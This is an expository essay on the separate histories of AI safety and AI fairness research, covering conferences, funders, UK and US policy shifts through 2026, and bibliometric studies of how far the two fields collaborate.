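Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop on fairness in machine learning at NIPS in December 2014. They were responding to a White House report on big data that warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it. In their call, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they asked which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful and how to test whether an existing classifier complied with a policy. They also asked whether a classifier could stay accurate once the public knew which signals it relied on. Security researchers had met this last problem ten years earlier, when spammers adapted to their filters.

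The FAT/ML workshop held its fifth edition in Stockholm in 2018, when it described its community as researchers, practitioners and policymakers. Its larger successor, the conference now called FAccT, had first met that February. For its 2019 edition, the conference, then called ACM FAT*, invited people from computer science, statistics, the humanities and law. Authors had to choose at least one of eight tracks, such as "Theory and Privacy" or "Law, Policy, and Humanistic/Critical Analysis", and each track had its own chairs so that suitable experts would review the papers. The suggested topics all came under fairness, accountability or transparency. They did not include adversarial examples, the control of robots or reward hacking, although the organisers said the list was not exhaustive. The conference therefore brought several disciplines together around only one of the four problems.

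The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which also began in February 2018, had a wider scope. Its organisers invited computer scientists, philosophers, economists and lawyers, and its topics included both fairness and value alignment. But AIES too divided its work by discipline, with separate programme chairs for AI, law, philosophy and jobs.

Safety engineers and AI researchers began meeting regularly in 2019, when workshops on safety started at two large general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Both workshops covered engineering standards and certification as well as the risks of more advanced systems, without splitting the two groups into separate tracks. The groups roughly matched the two communities Ward described in his 2020 blog post. Judging by what the National Academies found in 2025, the meetings had a limited effect on machine learning as a whole.

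In May 2021, Xinyun Chen, Dawn Song and five others held an ICLR workshop, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, to connect security researchers, who study attacks on models, with safety researchers, who design constraints such as a rule that a car must not hit pedestrians. They called it one of the "first attempts" to do this. That description understated earlier efforts, because a 2019 ICLR workshop had already accepted papers on both adversarial examples and safe reinforcement learning.

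All the speakers in 2021 appeared in one programme, but the papers were mostly about attacks on machine learning systems. Of the 50 papers listed, 30 have titles that mention adversaries, attacks, poisoned data or hidden backdoors, two have titles about safe reinforcement learning, and one has a title that mentions fairness. Titles are a rough guide, but the imbalance is large, as it was at the 2019 workshop.

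The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which first met in 2023, grew out of security research but also invited work on privacy, fairness, interpretability and verification. Its tracks separated research papers from surveys and position papers, so security and fairness researchers could submit to the same track. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, went further and made connecting safety, ethics and alignment its purpose.

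Specialised meetings continued alongside these. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers gathered shortly before that year's NeurIPS. They discussed deception, jailbreaks and sabotage by AI models, as well as cybersecurity and governance. They also discussed safety cases, a method from safety engineering that had evidently reached people working on advanced AI.

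### Donors, forums and recruitment

Much of the research on risks from advanced AI developed outside universities. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies how this research community formed. An epistemic culture is the habits and institutions through which a group decides what counts as knowledge. In an earlier talk at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Ahmed traced the community's ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Longtermism gives great weight to the interests of future generations, and an existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or future.

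Ahmed and colleagues looked at four kinds of activity:

- Online forums and career advice. A student can read about AI risk on a forum, get advice on which jobs would reduce it, and end up at an AI company or a research organisation.
- Forecasting. Estimates of when very capable AI will arrive affect which research seems urgent. Someone who expects it within three years has little reason to start a six-year project.
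- Research papers, which turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions, which draw newcomers towards questions that a funder has chosen. In 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI risk.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, these activities reinforce one another because the same people and ideas move between them. The Future Fund dissolved after its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in 2022, but the community kept growing. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study this community in depth and did not examine AI ethics in the same way, so their work can't show how unusual the community's habits are. Fairness researchers also have their own donors, meetings and career networks.

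*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Celia Ford's December 2025 article in Transformer, reported that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large donor with roots in effective altruism. Its grants went to universities and individual researchers as well as non-profits. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Donors with similar views pay for training programmes such as MATS, which matches people early in their careers with mentors. Applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years.

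Many of these researchers publish on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment for a living normally have to win the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum, for instance by writing good posts on LessWrong. The AI researcher David Krueger wrote in 2023 that colleagues outside universities gave three reasons for avoiding academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

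Researchers have good reasons to publish outside the conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in work on the newest models. Academic review also has problems, including reviewers who hand the job to a chatbot. But a small group that reviews its own work can miss what others already know. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, ignored the main academic venues and kept rediscovering existing methods. Biggio and Roli had made the same complaint about image researchers in 2017.

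Shared beliefs can also affect how people interpret evidence. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with studies from the 1970s that claimed apes could learn language. They warned that researchers who worry about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, especially when the same few people write most of the papers. They took the risk seriously and wanted more rigorous evidence.

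Funding can also bring communities together. In a 2024 paper that Ford cites, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how some academic language researchers took up mechanistic interpretability because students wanted advisers and funders wanted people to give grants to. This is consolidation in the sense used here, but which communities it reaches depends on the funders' interests. A donor who wants to prevent catastrophes, for example, has less reason to fund a study of unequal loan refusals.

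In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The NSF asked researchers to establish the safety of a whole system with a high level of confidence, using mathematical or empirical evidence. This work suited control engineers and specialists in formal verification as well as machine learning researchers, and none of them had to share a view about superintelligence or belong to a forum. Applicants went through the NSF's usual peer review, but two private donors, Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures, supplied part of the money.

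### Robustness, bias and oversight in the same rules

Officials who write general rules for AI can't easily confine themselves to one community's problem, because a hospital or bank needs rules for the whole system. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

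- valid and reliable, which includes accuracy and robustness
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST acknowledged that goals such as fairness and privacy can conflict, and left each organisation to weigh them for its own use. For instance, a bank that records applicants' race to check for discrimination has to store more sensitive data.

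The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, turns a similar list into legal requirements. It classifies some uses as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and override it. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it names poisoned training data and adversarial examples. It also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning trains on its own biased outputs.

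The hypothetical bank would have to consider all three articles, because the recession raises questions about robustness, the wrong refusals in group B about discrimination, and the overworked loan officers about oversight. Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

The rules give a bank's compliance department a reason to hire people from several communities. They do less to make those people work together, because the bank can assign each article to a different team. The rules also don't specify which fairness criterion the bank should meet.

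### Narrower government agendas in 2025 and 2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a broad remit. In November 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised tests for all the risks of new models, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the government's AI safety summit that month, told a committee of MPs in answer to the chair's question that he thought unacceptable bias was a safety risk, according to UK Parliament's record.

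On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and stated that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The announcement also introduced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

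Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute's first published evaluations, in May 2024, give some support for this, since they covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous agents and jailbreaks, but not discrimination. However, its stated remit did change. Experts told The Independent, in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that they worried about a turn from safety towards national security. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, because using general-purpose models in defence brings its own security risks.

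Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of his department would deal with bias, naming its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination. Bias therefore remained part of government policy but moved to a different office with a different budget. The challenge had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 for all its projects. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the institute's own programme for outside researchers, which offers up to £200,000 for a single grant and funds work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping capable systems under human control.

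The change in the United States went further, because the new administration removed the vocabulary of both communities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had covered both safety tests for powerful models and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, and three days later signed an order calling for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. In June the Commerce Department renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management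 framework.

The order of January 2025 gave "bias" another meaning by using it for political slant in a model's answers. Fairness researchers use the word for decisions that put a group at a disadvantage. A model could pass tests of political even-handedness and still put some groups at a disadvantage when deciding loans.

By late 2026 the American institute, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, received about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million, as well as £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The British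 institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

Funding does not guarantee access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from examining the newest American models. The British institute had resumed testing such models by 12 October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

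The word "safety" also returned to British policy. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He cited a letter in which the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and called its own conclusion highly uncertain (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). 10 Downing Street's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four principles: AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and incidents; independent experts should check their work; and the technology should serve the public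 good. These principles cover specification, human oversight and assurance. None mentions discrimination, though independent checks could include it.

### The dispute over resources and scope

Many fairness researchers believe that talk of distant catastrophes distracts from the harm AI already does. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter ignored present problems, such as exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. The argument includes a factual claim that attention or money for one set of problems comes at the expense of the other.

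The best evidence is against the claim that discussing existential risks from AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risks became more concerned about them but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more.

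Unlike someone reading a headline, an institute with a fixed number of staff has to choose what to test. In Britain, ministers set bias aside and added a team on crime in the same announcement. This only partly supports the argument that distant risks distract from present ones, because the ministers mainly moved resources towards weapons, hacking and fraud, which include present dangers.

Technical researchers can reply that broad social criticism is hard to turn into engineering. A bank told that its lending should not reproduce past injustice still doesn't know what cut-off to set or what to measure. The objection has some merit, as test researchers learned when they argued over definitions of fairness in the 1970s. But critics of commercial face classifiers turned their complaint into a test, and error rates for darker-skinned women fell. Statements about advanced AI can be just as hard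 to apply. "Humans must always retain control" is no more precise than "lending should be fair", and engineers are still looking for ways to measure either.

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson moved the dispute from time scales to power in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*. They observed that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. They argued that the technical agenda was inadequate because dangers depend on the people and institutions around a system as well as on its design. The question in their title is who decides what safety requires. For example, a debt collector might call a chatbot safe because it follows instructions perfectly and never produces an unexpected result, but the people it pressures into paying money they don't owe could reasonably disagree.

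In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They acknowledge that many safety researchers use the term differently, often with catastrophes from future systems in mind. But they argue that their definition is the better one to adopt because it lets people judge work on bias, privacy or loss of control by its merits instead of by the community it came from. Under this definition, everyone who worked on the four problems in order to prevent harm was doing AI safety, whether or not they used the name. But a funder can't use the definition to compare a small chance of a catastrophe with a large number of unfair refusals, and people in the dispute disagree most about that comparison.

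Fairness and safety researchers may not need to resolve their disagreements to work together. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), a paper on AI policy, borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people facing an urgent practical problem agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Countries with very different philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Both groups of researchers could likewise support a law that gives outside auditors access to models, since fairness researchers would use it to look for discrimination and safety researchers to look for deception.

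Stix and Maas supported their case with three examples from other technologies. In one, a public quarrel between two leading researchers in the early 2000s reduced nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field arguably lost a chance to influence policy. In another, scientists and social scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The examples illustrate the argument but don't prove it, because Stix and Maas chose only three and many other things affected the outcomes. They also warned that officials might come to see a divided community as a set of interest groups, and that the political mood could change before the community had achieved much. The mood did change in the United States, where the administration dropped the wording of both sides within months, though a united community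 might well have been no more able to prevent this.

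## How unified is the field when it is measured?

Studies that count papers and co-authors find that AI safety and AI ethics research are still mostly separate. However, the best-known figures overstate the separation, and each study defines "safety" differently. The studies also compare only these two communities, so they don't measure contact between others, such as control engineers and security researchers.

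### Maps of the literature up to 2023

In 2022 CSET's Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya looked for AI safety research on a map of scientific research that groups papers into clusters by their citations. According to CSET, "AI safety" had come to mean mainly technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended behaviour. Toner and Acharya searched for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, and found eight clusters with a significant amount of it.

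The three areas spanned eight clusters, which suggests that people working on the same kind of problem cited different literatures, although the number of clusters also depends on how finely CSET divided its map. The search term determined whether fairness and robustness appeared on the same map. Fairness was not one of the three areas, and Toner and Acharya did not claim that their list was complete. When CSET searched for trustworthy AI instead, it found 18 clusters, and its *Who Cares About Trust* lists algorithmic fairness, adversarial attacks and robotics among their subjects.

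In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Following citations from 11 influential papers brought the total to 2,783 candidates. They excluded papers that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, and papers too specific to one application to offer wider lessons. The second criterion would probably have excluded a study of a single model of infusion pump. The method therefore favoured general research over the application communities' own work, and fairness papers could be included only if they used one of the three safety words.

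Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts, and found four groups:

- People and society, with terms such as trust and accountability.
- Safe reinforcement learning and the control of agents under constraints.
- Supervised learning, especially accuracy on noisy data.
- Adversarial attacks and defences.

They conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of technology and isn't mainly about human extinction. Their counts support this. Of the eight types of risk they distinguished, noise and outliers was the most common, and undesirable behaviour, which includes theoretical work on superintelligent systems, was the least common. The field is broad, but that doesn't necessarily make it unified. Control and adversarial attacks still formed separate groups of terms, as their separate histories would suggest. The search ended on 1 November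 2023, so it missed most of the current research on language models.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship instead of topics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing generally, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. The safety keywords came from surveys built around the five problems of Amodei and colleagues, so safety here includes robustness.

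Roytburg and Miller called a paper "pure" if it matched only safety keywords or only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They found 44.6% pure safety papers, 45.9% pure ethics papers and 9.5% mixed ones. They labelled authors by combining the scores of their papers, so a single mixed paper, or one paper on each side, makes an author mixed. They built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%.

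Under Roytburg and Miller's own definitions, these links can't be what they describe, collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety and people who work exclusively on ethics. Of the 4,564 authors, 51.0% were mixed, 27.0% pure safety and 22.0% pure ethics. A paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords, which is impossible. Homophily among pure authors would therefore always be 100%.

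Their other results suggest what they counted. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. For every 100 links between the two groups, that implies about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

$$H=\frac{277+214}{277+214+100}\approx 0.831$$

This matches the published figure exactly, with no third group in the total, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, probably by which keywords were more common in each author's papers. Random links between two groups of this size would give a homophily of about 51%, so 83.1% is still well above chance. But that figure describes people who lean towards one side, and about half of them have published work that touches both.

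Some of the homophily is also automatic, because authors get their labels from papers they wrote together. If four people write two papers as a team and nothing else, all four get the same label, whatever the papers are about. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which does not remove this effect. A stricter test would be to shuffle the labels among papers and then recompute each author's label.

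The same shuffling test weakens another of Roytburg and Miller's conclusions, that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. With shuffled labels, they were still on 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore exists because a few people with many co-authors provide short routes through the whole network, regardless of how authors are labelled.

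Roytburg and Miller also call the connections unusually fragile because the chains depend so much on these people. But removing 200 well-connected authors had a similar effect when the labels were shuffled. The share of chains carried by the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8% in the original network and from 86.4% to 47.5% in the shuffled one.

The distances between authors give more direct evidence of a divide. Someone who has written a paper with you is one step away, and that person's other co-authors are two steps away. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. The divide makes such a connection about a fifth less likely, but most pairs would not be within five steps even without it.

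Co-authorship also misses looser forms of contact. A safety researcher who uses a method from a fairness paper creates no link in the network, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. They have since published their code and filtered data, so others can test different ways of labelling the authors.

### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh returned to the subject in 2026 and looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They used the same 3,555 ethics and safety papers that they checked for references to the other field. The safety papers extend the 2025 review's collection with work from selected laboratories and researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people in one field can respond to the other:

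- Radical confrontation is an active attempt to discredit the other side, for instance by arguing that its work on future threats hides present harm.
- Disengagement means not dealing with the substance of the other side's work.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means pursuing separate agendas side by side and mentioning the other field's concerns without examining how they interact.
- Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements openly and looking for work that both sides can do together, without pretending that every disagreement can be settled.

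To count these, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it connects the two fields' concerns. They treated scores of 3 or 4 as high. The table gives the results for the 3,536 papers whose full text was available.

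| | Low engagement | High engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Radical confrontation: 32 papers |
| High integration | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Open conflict is rare in published research on either side, whatever the tone of the public dispute. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to bridge the two sides (2.14% against 1.19%).

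The 95.4% needs careful reading because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal but measure only the absence of engagement. A paper on noisy images that has no reason to mention fairness gets the lowest score on both scales and counts as disengaged. They also did not score a pair of fields that everyone regards as united, so nobody knows what a normal figure would be.

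The checks leave some doubt about the small categories too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't independent. Only 100 of the papers they checked were randomly sampled from those the model had classified as disengaged. Misclassifying just 3% of the disengaged papers would put about 100 in the wrong category, which is more than all the bridging papers they found.

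That explanation cannot account for the absence of robustness and resistance to adversaries from all 59 bridging papers, when 20.19% of the disengaged papers dealt with it. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 would have. The bridging papers instead concentrated on values. Around 31% used moral reasoning as a remedy and 25% dealt with learned rewards, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each.

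Yet the fields share technical subjects. Ethics researchers study whether a model stays fair when the data change, and safety researchers study whether it stays accurate. Ethics papers now also cover jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Some researchers have moved methods between the subjects, as Creager and colleagues did when they adapted fairness methods to distribution shift. A technical paper like theirs could still get a low engagement score if it never discussed AI safety as a field. The absence of robustness from the 59 papers therefore shows that people who write about both fields neglect it, but it doesn't show that the fields share no methods.

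### Joint problems or separate communities?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between connecting communities, worldviews and research problems, and argue only for connecting the problems. Both fields already work on some of the same questions but rarely share results, so researchers in one can miss or duplicate work done in the other. People can also work on a well-defined problem without first agreeing about values or the likelihood of a catastrophe.

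Safeguards can conflict with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research showing that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. A team that tests only for toxic language would count the change as an improvement, while a team that tests only for bias might not know which safeguard caused the harm, so the two teams need a joint experiment. Roytburg and Miller propose a similar test, a benchmark that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks and to meet a group fairness criterion.

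Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name four other opportunities. Researchers in both fields doubt how much current evaluations can establish, and they could develop a shared account of the limits. They could study the release of open models, where safety researchers worry about misuse and ethics researchers worry about who controls the technology. They could ask whether several systems that are safe individually are also safe together, a subject that only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group addressed. They could also work on public oversight of companies that are racing one another.

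The case for keeping the communities separate is that it preserves epistemic diversity, meaning that different groups pursue different lines of inquiry. This matters because nobody knows in advance which assumptions will turn out to be wrong. People who share reviewers, funders and benchmarks are likely to make the same mistakes, which a separate group may notice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that a forced synthesis could weaken both lines of work. They also see practical advantages in separation. Disengagement can protect a technical project's funding from political disputes, and confrontation can reveal whose evidence a field treats as authoritative.

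The history of adversarial examples supports both sides. Image researchers asked different questions from spam researchers and found something that spam researchers had not expected. But the communities did not read each other's work, so others later reinvented an attack that security researchers had already described. Joint work on particular problems could reduce this duplication without merging the communities, provided that each keeps its own agenda. There is little evidence yet on how well this works, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified the bridging papers but did not test whether they led to better methods or policies.

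### How the definition of safety changes the result

In November 2026, Silva and Oduro reported on 69,290 main-track papers from ten machine learning, language processing and ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and everything else. A second stage kept ethics and safety papers only if that concern was a main goal. Safety grew from 34 papers (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025 by 69 papers.

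These figures depend on a narrow definition of safety. Silva and Oduro define it as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it matches the risks that trigger precautions under developers' own frameworks. Under their rules, an attack on a language model or an agent counts as safety research, but an attack on a single-purpose image classifier, such as making it misread traffic signs, counts as reliability research.

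Silva and Oduro compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 matched papers. They put 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers under ethics, but only 27.3% of the safety papers under safety. Another 31.0% of the safety papers went to reliability and 32.1% to the general class, which includes some cautious forms of reinforcement learning.

The definition also affects the trend. In 2020 there were few highly capable language models to attack, so much of the research on adversaries dealt with image classifiers and fell outside the definition of safety. Someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and on chatbots in 2025 would enter the count without changing field. Some of the growth from 0.5% to 6.4% must come from such moves, although Silva and Oduro's figures don't show how much. Interest in the safety of advanced models has clearly grown, but robustness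 research across machine learning may not have grown thirteenfold as a share of papers.

Roytburg and Miller blame the divide partly on separate conferences, but Silva and Oduro's data complicate this explanation. Of their confirmed safety papers, 97.1% appeared at machine learning and language conferences, as did 65.8% of the ethics papers. Many researchers from the two fields therefore already present at the same events, and this has evidently not been enough to make them work together.

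Safety and ethics papers use different evidence. Safety papers relied on automated metrics in 93.8% of cases and on studies with participants in 1.1%, compared with 68.5% and 9.8% for ethics papers. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Safety and ethics researchers would have to agree on what counts as evidence before they could run a joint study.

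Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in racial harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their rules usually classify social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their class, and found only three that described racial harm in safety terms. In some of the others, ethics researchers reported that safety measures such as toxicity filters harmed speakers of African American English, but did not describe this as a safety problem.

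The labels are reasonably reliable for broad trends. A second language model's labels matched the first's on 98% of decisions about whether a paper belonged to ethics or safety at all. Agreement was lower on whether the concern was a main goal of the paper, at 0.46 on the scale where 0 is chance. The study covers only titles and abstracts, so it misses discussion of race or safety later in a paper.

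### A ten-paper pilot on research norms

Common standards of evidence would be another sign of unity. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that researchers on advanced AI should adopt standards from safety-critical fields such as aviation. To see how far they already do, he coded ten papers: four on training with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on the internal workings of models, and one on robustness.

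Nine of the ten papers discussed remaining risks or limitations, a standard that Navaie describes as deliberately low. Only the three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness reported how a system performed in the worst case or under attack. Only one paper met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

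Ten papers are too few to describe a field. The 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%, so the practice could occur in more than a quarter of papers. Navaie also coded all ten papers himself, and nobody has yet checked his judgements. The measure can also miss replications, because they normally appear after the original paper, which therefore can't cite them. Navaie treats the results as indicative and is working on a larger sample of at least 30 papers with two coders.

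### Communities missing from the counts

None of the three recent collections covers the main conferences on robotics, control or computer security. Roytburg and Miller include the security-oriented SaTML, but it contributed only 130 of the 102,329 papers they started with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their 2026 collection on a search of general databases, so it may contain some papers from robotics and security venues, but they did not collect those venues' proceedings. The table applies each study's rules to five imaginary papers.

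| Imaginary paper | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic signs fool an image classifier (machine learning conference) | Safety | Safety, if the search or a listed laboratory supplied it | Reliability, outside both fields |
| Hidden instructions mislead a language-model agent (machine learning conference) | Safety | Safety, on the same condition | Safety |
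| A lender's model wrongly refuses one group more often (FAccT) | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics |
| A filter provably keeps a robot away from a wall (robotics conference) | Not covered | Covered only if the search found it | Not covered |
| Altered files evade a malware detector (security conference) | Not covered | Covered only if the search found it | Not covered |

The gaps in coverage are largest for control research. Two of the three studies miss control engineers who publish only at control conferences, however often they work with fairness or security researchers. These two studies also miss criminologists who test risk scores and publish in criminology journals.

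Another problem is that homophily can be high even when each group is deeply divided, because one label can cover several communities. Roytburg and Miller's safety group contains researchers on robustness, reward hacking and safe exploration. If people who attack image classifiers never wrote papers with people who train robots, all their links would still count as links within safety, and homophily would remain at 83.1%.

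The robustness, fairness, control and specification communities form six pairs. The safety-ethics comparison combines the three pairs that include fairness into one number and does not cover the other three. To measure all six, researchers would need the proceedings of the robotics, control and security conferences and would have to label papers by problem instead of field name. The best evidence on contact between machine learning researchers and safety engineers is still the National Academies' expert judgement.
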